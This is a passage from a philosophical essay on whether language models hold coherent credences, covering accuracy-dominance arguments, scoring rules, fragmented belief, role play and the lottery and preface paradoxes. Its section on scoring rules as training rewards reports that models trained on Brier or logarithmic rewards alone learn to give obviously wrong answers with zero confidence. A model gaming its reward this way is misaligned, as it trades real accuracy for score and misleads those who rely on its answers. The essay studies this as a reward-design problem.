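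Goldstein also assumes that the model is uncertain about likelihoods, on the grounds that training texts contain varied claims about how likely things are and that developers often penalise extreme predictions. But coherence under greedy selection doesn't require certainty. If one hypothesis has more than half the weight, its answer to every question is the most likely one, and the outputs are as coherent as the hypothesis. Goldstein's own general statement of the result requires the leading hypothesis to have less than half the weight. A model that gave a weight of 0.6 to the set 21%, 25% and 46% would output those numbers, and a penalty on extreme predictions would not prevent this.

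Training that scores stated probabilities by the Brier score once the facts are known could produce such a model. The training would have to introduce new answers, because the answers in Goldstein's example that score best on average, 20% for A, 20% for B and 30% for "A or B", are still incoherent. The model must sometimes output a number like 21% before a reward can make that output more common. Nothing in the architecture prevents this, since a network can combine several hypotheses in its middle layers or in written reasoning before it answers.

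Goldstein sets aside training on human feedback because a model trained this way still selects words by their probabilities. That is true, but the selection method doesn't determine which word is most likely. His argument gives a good reason to expect incoherence from a model that only imitates text, but it doesn't support the "never" in his title.

A language model might have coherent credences inside, whatever it outputs. Goldstein replies that beliefs produce actions by combining with desires, whereas a language model produces a word because the word is probable. He grants that a network could in principle develop credences and desires that control its token probabilities, but he thinks its actions would still lack the coherence that belief requires. This conclusion depends on the disputed claim that the outputs must be incoherent. Training by reward also makes good outputs probable, so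 the contrast between probable words and valuable ones is less sharp than he suggests. And explaining an output by token probabilities doesn't rule out explaining it by beliefs, since we explain people's actions by their beliefs even though their neurons cause the same movements.

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that ChatGPT is not a thinker, because thinkers are by nature rational and ChatGPT, if it thinks at all, doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. Betz and Richardson similarly infer the absence of beliefs from incoherence, but Stoljar and Zhang's conclusion is stronger.

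### A new agent in each conversation

Goldstein's result concerns questions asked in separate sessions. In a single conversation, the model's input includes its earlier answers. Once it has given 30% for A and 40% for B, a capable model can work out that "A or B" must be 70%. Goldstein suggests that each context might therefore have its own agent, with beliefs and desires that end when the conversation does.

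These agents can each be coherent and still disagree, even when the same network produces them. Suppose the model in his example treats its earlier answers as settled. The order of the questions can then change its probability for "A or B". If the user asks about A first, the model answers 30%, which fits only hypothesis 1, so it goes on to give 40% for B and 70% for "A or B". If she asks about "A or B" first, it answers 30%, which rules out hypothesis 1, and it might then give 10% for A and 20% for B.

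Coherence of this kind can also reduce accuracy. Under the original weights, the expected Brier penalty for the set 30%, 40% and 70% is 0.088 higher than for the averages, while the penalty for the incoherent answers from separate sessions is only 0.056 higher. The model's later answers in the coherent set are consistent with a first answer that was a poor estimate.

Goldstein compares this to what philosophers call resolute choice, in which a person sticks to an earlier decision even though she now prefers something else. It is unclear whether such a person has coherent preferences that her first choice created, or incoherent preferences that no longer affect what she does. Similarly, a language model's consistent answers in a conversation might come from an opinion, or from a rule of not contradicting the text so far.

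### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the second possibility with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot need not select any object. It can produce each answer to fit the ones before, and name something suitable at the end. If the user has it generate the last answer again, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Its answers were consistent throughout, although there was never a fact about which object it had in mind. (A chatbot could avoid this by recording an object in hidden notes at the start.)

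Shanahan and colleagues think the character a chatbot plays is like the object in the game. The network is a simulator that can continue a text as many different characters, and the conversation gradually narrows down which ones fit. We can talk about what a character believes, as we do with a character in a play, but the simulator itself has no beliefs and no voice of its own. When a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup calls France the champions, it is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018.

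If this is right, Goldstein's three hypotheses might be the opinions of three characters. The incoherent answers would then come from different characters, and nobody would hold them all.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which have only been pre-trained. Later training gives chatbots a more stable character. On the web page *Large Language Models*, Shanahan allows that changes to the systems could gradually make it legitimate to say literally that they have beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, argue that some characters are now stable enough to recognise from one conversation to the next. They describe an experiment in which researchers had models play 275 roles and recorded the average activations for each. In one model, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles, although its activations have thousands of dimensions.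 In all three models tested, the direction that accounted for the most variation separated the usual helpful assistant from characters such as ghosts and demons.

Beckmann and Butlin also think a conversation has more unity than its transcript. As a network processes text, it stores the results of its computations at each word and draws on them later. When Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore treat the processing of one conversation by one model as a good candidate for a mind. They also consider a persona a serious candidate, either within a conversation or across all of a model's conversations. If the assistant persona is a single subject across conversations, contradictory answers from two sessions could mean that one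 subject is incoherent after all.

Whether a role changes more than a model's words is partly an empirical question. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which a direction in the activations that separated true claims from false ones depended on the persona. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports that the effect on the model's internal representation of truth depends on how the role is induced. A model playing Aristotle denies that the Earth orbits the Sun, but prompting it into such a role changed that representation little. Training on a narrow harmful task, which can make a model malicious in general, changed it much more. The prompting result is hard to reconcile with the idea that there are only roles, since something about how the model represents truth seems to stay the same while the role changes.

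### Several bodies of credence in one system

An intermediate view treats a language model as something between a single believer and many temporary ones. People's answers also depend on how they are asked. In an example from Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when someone asks whether the name was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." No single credence in "the name was Gretl" explains both responses. The model that knew about Tereshkova in one direction but not the other is similar.

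Egan's main case comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. As Egan develops the example, Lewis used one consistent picture of the town on the street and another by the tracks, and never behaved as if the town had an impossible shape. A single incoherent set of credences would not explain this, because it wouldn't predict which way Lewis pointed when someone asked for north. Egan compares Lewis's beliefs to an atlas from which Lewis selected different maps in different places.

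One way to make this exact is to represent a believer by a list of pairs, each with a coherent credence function and the type of context in which it guides behaviour. Elga and Rayo use a similar device, an access table, which lists the information available to a person under each condition. The type of context may not be enough to determine which credence function guides behaviour, since two can be active at once. Egan describes a chess player who plays expertly while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice. Similarly, a language model's stated probabilities and its actions might draw on different credence functions within one session.

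The theory can fit any outputs if every wording of a question counts as a separate context. The table of credences is then just a list of the model's outputs and explains none of them. Elga and Rayo therefore warn against dividing the conditions too finely. For a language model, a set of credences should at least predict answers other than those used to identify it. For example, if a model has one set of credences for forecasting and another for writing fiction, the forecasting set should predict its answers to new forecasting questions, including reworded ones.

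Having divided beliefs isn't always irrational. Egan argues that a person who forms some beliefs unreliably may be better off keeping them separate from her other opinions, because they could do more damage if they mixed. He leaves open how divided a person's beliefs can be before she counts as several believers sharing a body.

### Whose incoherence it is

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.9 in one session and would give not-A 0.1 if asked. In another session, it gives not-A 0.3 and would give A 0.7 if asked. A researcher who records the number given in each session gets the familiar pair of 0.9 for A and 0.3 for not-A. Assigning 0.8 and 0.2 instead dominates that pair.

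If the two sessions are separate believers, each has coherent credences that no other credences dominate. If they are roles without a believer, there are no beliefs for the theorem to apply to. If the model as a whole is a single believer, and both sessions' answers express its one set of credences, then those credences are incoherent.

Whether a fragmented believer should unify its opinions depends on how we add up accuracy. Its two credences in A are 0.9 and 0.7, with a combined penalty of 0.10 if A is true and 1.30 if A is false. If both became 0.8, the totals would fall to 0.08 and 1.28. The sums are the same for two people with credences of 0.9 and 0.7, and we don't call two people irrational because they would have a lower combined penalty if they agreed. So we can't tell from these sums whether we have one believer or two, and the lower totals alone don't give the system a reason to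 unify. Someone who wants to criticise the system must first show that it is one believer and that its fragments should share a total. They must also show that unifying the fragments would produce something like the average rather than spread the worse opinion, as happens in the cases where Egan defends division.

A user who adopts 0.9 and 0.3 as her own credences is incoherent on every one of these views. If she treats the sessions as two coherent and equally reliable advisers and averages their opinions, she gets 0.8 for A and 0.2 for not-A, which is the projection. This is no accident. If one session gives A the probability $a$ and the other gives not-A the probability $b$, the average and the projection both assign A

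$$\frac{a+(1-b)}{2}$$

If she trusts the first session twice as much as the second, the weighted average gives A a probability of about 0.83. The resulting pair no longer dominates the original, because if A is false, its penalty is 1.39, compared with 1.30 for the original.

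## Which scoring rules the argument needs and what changes with the choice

The accuracy argument works for many scoring rules but not all, and the replacements that dominate under one rule may not dominate under another. If the Brier score counted errors about A double, the weighted average of the two sessions, about 0.83 for A and 0.17 for not-A, would dominate 0.9 and 0.3. The penalty would fall from 0.11 to 0.08 if A is true and from 2.11 to 2.08 if A is false.

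### Strict propriety

Write $s(1,x)$ for the penalty on giving probability $x$ to a true proposition and $s(0,x)$ for the penalty on giving it to a false one. The rule is strictly proper if, for every $p$ from 0 to 1, the expected penalty

$$p\,s(1,x)+(1-p)\,s(0,x)$$

is lowest at $x=p$ and nowhere else. Someone with credence $p$ then expects any other number to score worse. Pettigrew (2015), in *Accuracy and the Credence-Belief Connection*, gives the logarithmic and spherical scores as further examples of strictly proper rules. Absolute error, the plain distance from the truth, is not strictly proper.

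| Rule | Penalty if true | Penalty if false |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | $(1-x)^2$ | $x^2$ |
| Logarithmic | $-\ln x$ | $-\ln(1-x)$ |
| Spherical | $-x/\sqrt{x^2+(1-x)^2}$ | $-(1-x)/\sqrt{x^2+(1-x)^2}$ |
| Absolute error | $1-x$ | $x$ |

The spherical score depends only on the direction of the vector $(x, 1-x)$. Its expected penalty is lowest when this vector points the same way as $(p, 1-p)$, which happens only at $x=p$.

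For absolute error, the expected penalty for reporting $x$ with a credence of $p$ is $p+(1-2p)x$. If $p$ is below one half, the penalty is smallest at $x=0$, so someone with a credence of 1/3 expects to do best by reporting 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this undermines the accuracy argument with an example in which exactly one of three propositions is true. Coherent credences of 1/3 in each have a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 in every world. Credences of 0 in all three are incoherent, but their total error is only 1 in every world, so they dominate the coherent credences. For a claim and its negation, the penalties in the two worlds always sum to 2, so no pair of credences can dominate another.

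Joyce's 1998 conditions excluded absolute error by requiring that the midpoint between two equally inaccurate sets of credences be more accurate than either. He reasoned that if a change doesn't improve accuracy, making the same change again shouldn't improve it either. Patrick Maher objected that this reasoning supports only a weaker condition, under which the midpoint is at least as accurate as the two sets. Absolute error meets the weaker condition, and Joyce's theorem fails without the stronger one.

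### Continuity and additivity

A rule is continuous if its penalties never jump when a credence changes slightly. The earlier example of a person scored on her beliefs as well as her credences shows why the theorem needs continuity or a similar condition. Adding the penalties for beliefs and disbeliefs to the Brier score gives a strictly proper rule that jumps at 0.9 and 0.1, and under this rule no other credences dominate the incoherent pair 0.9 and 0.3.

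Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, thinks such jumps in score could be reasonable, because knowledge might require a minimum credence and have a special value, or because complete certainty of a falsehood might be especially bad. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, he replaces continuity with a weaker condition and proves that this condition is both sufficient and necessary for the dominance result.

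The standard proof also assumes additivity, which means that the penalty for a set of probabilities is the sum of the penalties for its members. Pruss regards this as a simplification and gives an example in which it seems wrong. Alice and Darin are guessing Bob's age. Alice gives 0.9 to his being 77 and 0.1 to 78, while Darin gives 0.9 to 27 and 0.1 to 28. Both give 0 to every other single age, and they agree on every claim that covers more than one age. Both sets of probabilities are incoherent. If Bob is 76, Alice seems closer to the truth, and if he is 26, Darin does. But they disagree only about the ages 27, 28, 77 and 78, all of which are wrong in both cases, so an additive rule must give the same difference between their scores whether Bob is 76 or 26.

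The later version of the theorem drops additivity and requires only continuity and strict propriety. Pettigrew's original proof contained a mistake, but Michael Nielsen and Pruss have since given correct proofs.

### The replacement depends on the rule

Under the logarithmic score, the pair 0.9 and 0.3 has a penalty of 0.462 if A is true and 3.507 if it is false. A coherent pair of $x$ and $1-x$ has penalties of $-2\ln x$ and $-2\ln(1-x)$, so it dominates the original when

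$$\sqrt{0.63}<x<1-\sqrt{0.03}$$

or from about 0.794 to 0.827. The same calculation for the other rules gives different ranges:

| Rule | Values for A that dominate | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 0.766 to 0.793 | 0.787 |
| Brier | 0.776 to 0.806 | 0.800 |
| Logarithmic | 0.794 to 0.827 | 0.821 |

The Brier projection averages 0.9 and 0.7, while the logarithmic projection takes the geometric mean of the corresponding odds. Odds of 9 to 1 and 7 to 3 give $\sqrt{21}$, or about 4.58 to 1, which is a probability of 0.821. Moving to 0.821 lowers the logarithmic penalty by 0.067 whether A is true or false. Under the Brier score, it raises the penalty from 1.30 to about 1.35 if A is false, so it does not dominate the original probabilities under that score.

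A user who accepts both of these scores can still adopt 0.8 and 0.2, which dominates the original pair under either. If she also accepts the spherical score, no coherent pair dominates the original under all three, because the spherical range ends just below the start of the logarithmic one. Her present numbers are dominated under each score, but any coherent replacement risks a higher penalty on at least one of them.

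Bronfman's objection is that if several measures of accuracy are legitimate and each favours different replacements, perhaps a person may rationally keep her incoherent credences. One reply is that dominated credences are defective whether or not anyone can say what to do about it. On this view, her credences are defective if some rival dominates them on each legitimate measure, even if the rival is different each time.

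Another reply is that each person has her own single measure and should adopt a set that dominates hers on that measure. This provides advice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about assuming that everyone has settled on a single measure when the philosophical arguments leave many open. Someone who thinks that accuracy is one objective quantity, and that we don't know which formula describes it, also can't give this reply, because on that view there is correct advice but nobody can identify it.

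A philosopher could avoid the problem by showing that only one rule is legitimate. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew derived the Brier score from conditions that include tying inaccuracy to straight-line distance. If we replace that distance with the sum of the absolute differences and keep their other conditions, we get absolute error instead. Their derivation therefore excludes absolute error by assuming straight-line distance, and they give no independent reason for that assumption.

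### Some propositions matter more

Accuracy about the fundamental constants of physics matters more to most people than accuracy about the number of blades of grass on a lawn. An additive rule can allow for this by multiplying the penalty for each proposition by a fixed weight. The theorem still holds, but the projection moves. If errors about A count $k$ times as much as errors about not-A, the projection of 0.9 and 0.3 under the weighted Brier score gives A a probability of

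$$\frac{0.9k+0.7}{k+1}$$

which is 0.80 for equal weights, 0.85 for a weight of three, and close to 0.9 for a very large weight. The number that matters more moves less, although nothing suggests that it was more reliable.

A researcher can introduce such weights unintentionally. If they ask about A in two wordings, get 0.9 both times, and ask about not-A once, the second wording doubles A's weight, and the ordinary projection gives A about 0.83.

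Ben Levinstein points out that the importance of a proposition can also depend on what is true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, claims about a person's well-being matter much more in worlds where you meet and fall in love with them. Levinstein showed that the theorem can fail when weights vary in this way. Suppose errors in a doctor's credence that a growth is malignant have a weight of three if it is malignant and one if it isn't, while errors in her credence that it isn't malignant always have a weight of one.

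| Malignant, not malignant | Penalty if malignant | Penalty if not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

The incoherent pair scores better in both worlds. The doctor could avoid this result by scoring her credences with fixed weights and considering the harm of a missed cancer only when she decides on treatment. This separates the accuracy of an opinion from the harm an error would do, but someone who thinks a measure of accuracy should reflect importance will not accept the separation.

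### Whether propriety assumes the conclusion

The definition of strict propriety uses the weights $p$ and $1-p$, which already obey the probability axioms. Norton (2016), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, argues that any proof that credences must be probabilities needs premises at least as strong as its conclusion. He thinks the result comes from adjusting the scoring rule to produce it, and that the idea of accuracy contributes little.

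Pruss develops the charge by imagining someone who thinks some incoherent credences are rational and who has a workable way of making decisions with them. If an option's possible payoffs are $y_1<\dots<y_m$, she values it at

$$y_1+\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(y_{i+1}-y_i)\,c(\text{payoff}>y_i)$$

The agent starts with the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by her credence that she will get it. With credences of 0.9 in A and 0.3 in not-A, she values a ticket that pays 10 if A at 9, and a ticket that pays 10 if not-A at 3. The two tickets together pay 10 for certain, so she values them together at 10, not 12. After buying the first for 9, she will refuse to pay 3 for the second, because she would be sure to lose 2. Pruss shows that this method avoids Dutch books if she gives logical truths credence 1, gives contradictions credence 0, and never gives a proposition more credence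 than something it entails.

The usual reason for requiring propriety is that a rational person shouldn't have to change her credences without new evidence just because she expects other credences to be more accurate. Pruss's character finds this convincing and applies it to her own incoherent credences. But if the theorem's conclusion holds, some coherent set is more accurate than hers in every world. Her method always ranks what is better in every world higher, so she would have to switch without new evidence. She therefore rejects one of the conditions that lead to the theorem, most likely strict propriety. Pruss concludes that the accuracy arguments give only modest support to probabilism, though he doesn't defend incoherent credences himself.

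Joyce's later defence of propriety assumes that every coherent set of credences is the only rational response to some possible body of evidence. He argues that for each set there is a possible world where the credences match the objective chances, and that someone who learned only those chances would have to adopt them. Alan Hájek objects that some propositions, such as those about the chances themselves, may not have chances. Another objection is that a parallel argument would protect incoherent credences. If a mischievous god convinced someone that an incoherent set was the only rational response to her evidence, she would seem to have to adopt that set too. Restricting the assumption to coherent sets would presuppose what Joyce is trying to prove.

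Other defences don't begin with a coherent person's expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes one that Robbie Williams and Pettigrew based on a remark by Frank Ramsey. Ramsey thought that if someone is going to have the same opinion about every yellow toadstool, her credence that one is unwholesome should be the proportion that are. Suppose, then, that someone gives the same credence $x$ to $n$ propositions, of which $k$ are true. Her total penalty is

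$$k\,s(1,x)+(n-k)\,s(0,x)$$

and Williams and Pettigrew require it to be lowest at $x=k/n$. Dividing by $n$ gives the formula in the definition of strict propriety, but $k/n$ is now a proportion of truths and not anyone's credence. They prove that, together with continuity and additivity, this requirement allows exactly the strictly proper rules. It also excludes absolute error. When one proposition in three is true, a credence of 0 in each has a total error of 1, and the correct proportion has 4/3.

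A critic can ask why the proportion should matter when the propositions have nothing in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about calibration, using the example of credences of 1/3 in three unrelated claims: that Djibouti is the capital of Ghana, that Serena Williams is a badminton player, and that Doris Lessing wrote *The Golden Notebook*. It isn't obvious that these credences are best when exactly one of the claims is true.

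Levinstein, building on work by Mark Schervish, scores credences by the decisions they lead to. In a simple case, a ticket pays 1 if A is true, and its price $t$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Someone with credence $x$ buys whenever $t$ is below $x$. Compared with someone who knows the truth, she loses on average

$$\int_x^1(1-t)\,dt=\frac{(1-x)^2}{2}\quad\text{if A is true}$$

$$\int_0^x t\,dt=\frac{x^2}{2}\quad\text{if A is false}$$

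which is half the Brier score. Other continuous distributions of decisions produce other strictly proper rules. However, this makes accuracy valuable because it pays, whereas Joyce wanted a reason for coherence that did not depend on practical success.

Every valid argument has premises at least as strong as its conclusion, so Norton's charge is serious only if nobody would accept strict propriety without already accepting probabilism. The examples of Ramsey's toadstools and the ticket buyer make that doubtful. They don't show that strict propriety is required, and someone who sees value in incoherent credences can still question the role they give to proportions or betting.

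### Whether accuracy depends on the description

Fitelson, in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism*, adapts a problem that David Miller raised about predictions. Suppose two objects are both moving at 10 metres per second. One forecaster predicts 11 for each, and another predicts 12 and 8. The first is closer on both. But we could describe the same facts by the sum of the velocities and by the first velocity plus twice the second:

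| | First velocity | Second velocity | Sum | First plus twice second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Forecaster 1 | 11 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Forecaster 2 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 28 |

The second forecaster is now closer to the truth on both new quantities. These carry the same information as the velocities, since anyone can recover the velocities from them. If credences are estimates of numerical truth values, as Joyce holds, a similar change of description might alter which credences are more accurate. Accuracy dominance would then depend on an arbitrary choice of language.

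A defender of Joyce can reply that the redescriptions Fitelson needs are nonlinear transformations of credences, which Joyce's theory excludes. They violate his condition that moving a single credence closer to the truth always improves accuracy, so they no longer measure the same thing. Critics may regard this as a preference for one description over another, but the preference has a reason, since a credence in A is an estimate of whether A is true. There is no comparable reason to prefer the two velocities to their sum.

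### Scoring rules as training rewards

Developers also use scoring rules to train models. Pre-training uses a logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. It does not separately penalize the probabilities of the other tokens. A rule that scored credences only in true propositions would be useless, since someone certain of every proposition, true or false, would never get a penalty. This can't happen with a network's token predictions because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1. But the rule rewards predicting the text, including any mistakes in it, and doesn't compare the network's answers to separate questions.

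In later training, a common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states a confidence $q$ in its answer, this reward doesn't depend on $q$, so it doesn't encourage the model to state its confidence honestly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. A correct answer then earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$. The expected reward is highest when $q$ equals the answer's actual probability $p$ of being correct, and its value is then $p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

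They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, having removed some of the necessary paragraphs. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, among answers with similar confidence:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
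| None beyond pre-training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the value expected if the model claimed to be certain of every answer. Prompting it to analyse its uncertainty first reduced the calibration error only to 0.34. The training therefore made more difference than the prompt, although the calibration error of 0.21 on other datasets is still large.

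The correctness reward is essential because without it, a model can give an obviously wrong answer, state a confidence of 0, and receive a perfect Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the Brier or logarithmic score alone had an accuracy close to zero. Adding the correctness reward isn't always enough. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward for an honest confidence is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. On such questions, the model gets a higher expected reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0. On the hardest questions in one dataset, accuracy was 9.6% with the doubled penalty, compared with 21.0% for the correctness reward alone and 20.3% for the correctness reward with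 the ordinary Brier penalty.

The choice of reward affects the result even among rewards that make honesty and effort optimal, because training stops short of the optimum. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that penalize overstating confidence less than understating it by the same amount, and others that do the reverse. The models' errors were mostly in the direction their reward penalized less, and the right-or-wrong reward produced the most overconfidence.

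More recent work extends the idea to probabilities that a model assigns directly to a list of options. *SanSi* (2026) and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describe a reward for a randomly drawn option $a$ of $c_a-p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise, and $p_a$ is its probability. Training raises the probability of each drawn option in proportion to its reward, so the average change follows

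$$\sum_a (c_a-p_a)\nabla p_a=-\frac12\nabla\sum_a(p_a-c_a)^2$$

and therefore lowers the Brier score. When developers know the correct option in advance, *Narrow Decision Models* recommends training on a scoring rule directly, since this reaches the same optimum without the randomness of drawing options.

None of these rewards depends on whether answers to related questions fit together. If a model reported the true probability of each answer given the same information, its numbers would be coherent, but training doesn't fully achieve this. Damani and colleagues added up the confidences their models stated for rival answers to the same question, at most one of which could be correct. With the Brier-type reward, the sums were close to 1 on the kind of question used in training. On other kinds they often exceeded 1, though by less than with the right-or-wrong reward.

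### Stated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1

Language models sometimes output a probability of 0% or 100%. Under the Brier score, assigning 100% to a false claim incurs a penalty of 1. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is infinite, so a single such error makes a model's average penalty infinite, however well it did on everything else.

The infinite penalty also affects the choice of a replacement. If a model gives A a probability of 1 and not-A 0.3, the projection under the Brier score is 0.85 and 0.15. Under the logarithmic score, any coherent pair that gives A a value above about 0.837 and below 1 dominates. It lowers the penalty if A is true and makes it finite if A is false. There is no best dominating pair, because the guaranteed gain grows as the value for A approaches 1, but at exactly 1 the penalty if A is false is infinite again and the pair no longer dominates.

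Researchers can avoid infinite penalties by clipping extreme probabilities, which means replacing them with slightly less extreme ones before scoring. For a suitably scaled logarithmic reward, Tan and colleagues recommend keeping confidences between 1/203 and 202/203, which also removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. The choice of limit affects the score. If a model gives a false claim a probability of 100%, the penalty is about 4.6 after clipping to 99% and about 9.2 after clipping to 99.99%.

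## When inconsistent assertions show removable error

Language models usually don't give probabilities. A chatbot asked who directed *Fight Club* normally just names someone, and that assertion is either true or false. A set of assertions is inconsistent if they can't all be true together, so an inconsistent set always contains at least one falsehood. But whether some other set of assertions would have been more accurate in every world depends on the penalty for a false assertion relative to the credit for a true one.

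### Points for true and false assertions

Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, imagines an author who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. Each true belief earns her $R$ points, each false belief costs her $W$, and a proposition she doesn't believe earns nothing. The same scheme works for assertions if silence takes the place of not believing. (Higher scores are better here, unlike the penalties used for probabilities.)

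If a claim has probability $p$, asserting it earns on average

$$pR-(1-p)W$$

which is more than the 0 points for silence exactly when

$$p>\frac{W}{R+W}$$

If the penalty for a false assertion equals the reward for a true one, the probability threshold for asserting a claim is 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.75 if the penalty is three times the reward, and to 0.9 if it is nine times the reward.

Suppose a model asserts A in one session and not-A in another. Exactly one of these is true, so together they score $R-W$ in every world. If $W$ is greater than $R$, the model would have scored better in every world by asserting neither. If $W$ were smaller than $R$, asserting both would always score better than asserting neither, and Easwaran finds this so odd that he assumes $W$ is at least as large as $R$.

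Such contradictions can be common. A program that answered "no" whenever the token probability of "yes" was below one half would deny both a claim and its negation in 41% of the pairs that Li and colleagues tested. It would score $R-W$ on each of those pairs.

Easwaran's scheme also counts against some consistent answers. Suppose a model asserts A but stays silent on "A or B". If it instead asserted "A or B" and stayed silent on A, it would get the same score when A is true and when A and B are both false, and $R+W$ more when only B is true. The second answer therefore weakly dominates the first.

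### Three claims that can't all be true

Larger inconsistent sets of assertions aren't always dominated. In an example from Goldstein, A and B can't both be true, and a model's probability of answering "yes" is 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". These probabilities are coherent. But if the program always picks the more likely answer, the model answers "no" to A, "no" to B and "yes" to "A or B", so it makes three assertions that can't all be true.

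Exactly two of the three assertions are true in every world. If A is true, only "not-A" is false. If B is true, only "not-B" is false, and if neither is true, only "A or B" is false. The set therefore always scores $2R-W$, and asserting nothing is certain to score better only if $W$ is more than twice $R$.

Here is how it compares with some consistent answers when $R$ and $W$ are both 1:

| World | Not-A, not-B, A or B | Not-A, not-B, neither | A, not-B, A or B | Only "A or B" |
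|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| B is true | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Neither is true | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Average on the model's probabilities | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The consistent sets of three can earn 3 points, but they lose a point if the model has picked the wrong world. Asserting only "A or B" never scores better than the inconsistent set and scores worse if neither claim is true, even though it looks more careful.

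### Why no other set dominates

Easwaran proves a general result that covers this case. Suppose that, from a list of claims, someone asserts every claim to which a given probability function assigns more than $W/(R+W)$, and none to which it assigns less. Each choice to assert or stay silent then maximizes the expected score for that claim. The expected total score is the sum of these expected scores, so no other set of assertions has a higher expected total. A set that scored better in every world would have a higher expected total, so no set does. If the function gives every world positive probability, no other set even weakly dominates this one.

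A function that gives each world a probability of 1/3 is enough for Goldstein's three assertions. It gives each assertion 2/3 and each negation 1/3. When $W$ is less than $2R$, the threshold is below 2/3, so nothing dominates the set.

For Easwaran, beliefs are basic and the probability function is just a mathematical way of summarizing them, so it doesn't have to match any probabilities in the model. A researcher can therefore apply the result to a list of answers without choosing a readout or assuming that the model has credences.

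This also makes dominance a lenient test. The model's own probability for not-A is 0.6, which is below the threshold once $W$ is more than $1.5R$. Between $1.5R$ and $2R$, nothing dominates the three assertions, but by the model's probabilities, asserting only "A or B" would be better. If $W$ is $1.8R$, for example, asserting all three is certain to score $0.2R$, while asserting only "A or B" scores $0.44R$ on average.

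A simple count shows when silence is certain to be better. If at most $m$ of $n$ assertions can be true together, their score is at most

$$mR-(n-m)W$$

which is negative when the threshold is above $m/n$. That fraction is 1/2 for a claim and its negation and 2/3 for Goldstein's set. Inconsistency is therefore easiest to condemn when a large share of the assertions must be false.

In *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*, Fitelson presents a related version from his work with Easwaran, which became the paper *Accuracy, Coherence and Evidence*. In this version, a person judges every proposition true or false, and her inaccuracy is the number of judgements she gets wrong. Her judgements are consistent if there is some world in which they are all correct. Fitelson proposes the weaker requirement that no other set of judgements weakly dominates hers. Anyone with consistent judgements meets it,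 and so does anyone whose evidence makes each of her beliefs more likely true than false, even if those beliefs are inconsistent. He argues that requiring consistency can conflict with the evidence.

### The lottery and the preface

This conflict arises in two well-known puzzles. In the lottery paradox, exactly one of 1,000 tickets will win, and each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one ticket will win, has inconsistent beliefs. But she is wrong about only one ticket, so she scores $1000R-W$ in every world. Nothing dominates her beliefs as long as $W$ is less than $999R$.

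In the preface paradox, an author believes every claim in her carefully researched book. She also knows that earlier books on the subject all contained mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers surely does too. The preface and the claims in the book can't all be true. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, each is 99% likely to be true, and mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one mistake is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. If a false belief loses nine times as many points as a true one gains, all 301 beliefs have probabilities above the threshold of 0.9, so no other set of beliefs dominates them.

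The author could become consistent by giving up one claim, say the seventeenth, because that claim might be the only mistake. But it is 99% likely to be true, so giving it up lowers her expected score by $0.9R$. Nearly all the expected errors would also remain, because the other 299 claims would be no more accurate than before.

Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, draws the lesson that people can't safely combine uncertain conclusions with "and", but he partly rehabilitates the practice as a "lossy" rule. With probabilities, the loss arises because the chances of error can add up. If two claims each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that both are true may be as low as 0.98. With 100 such claims, the probability that all are true may be 0.

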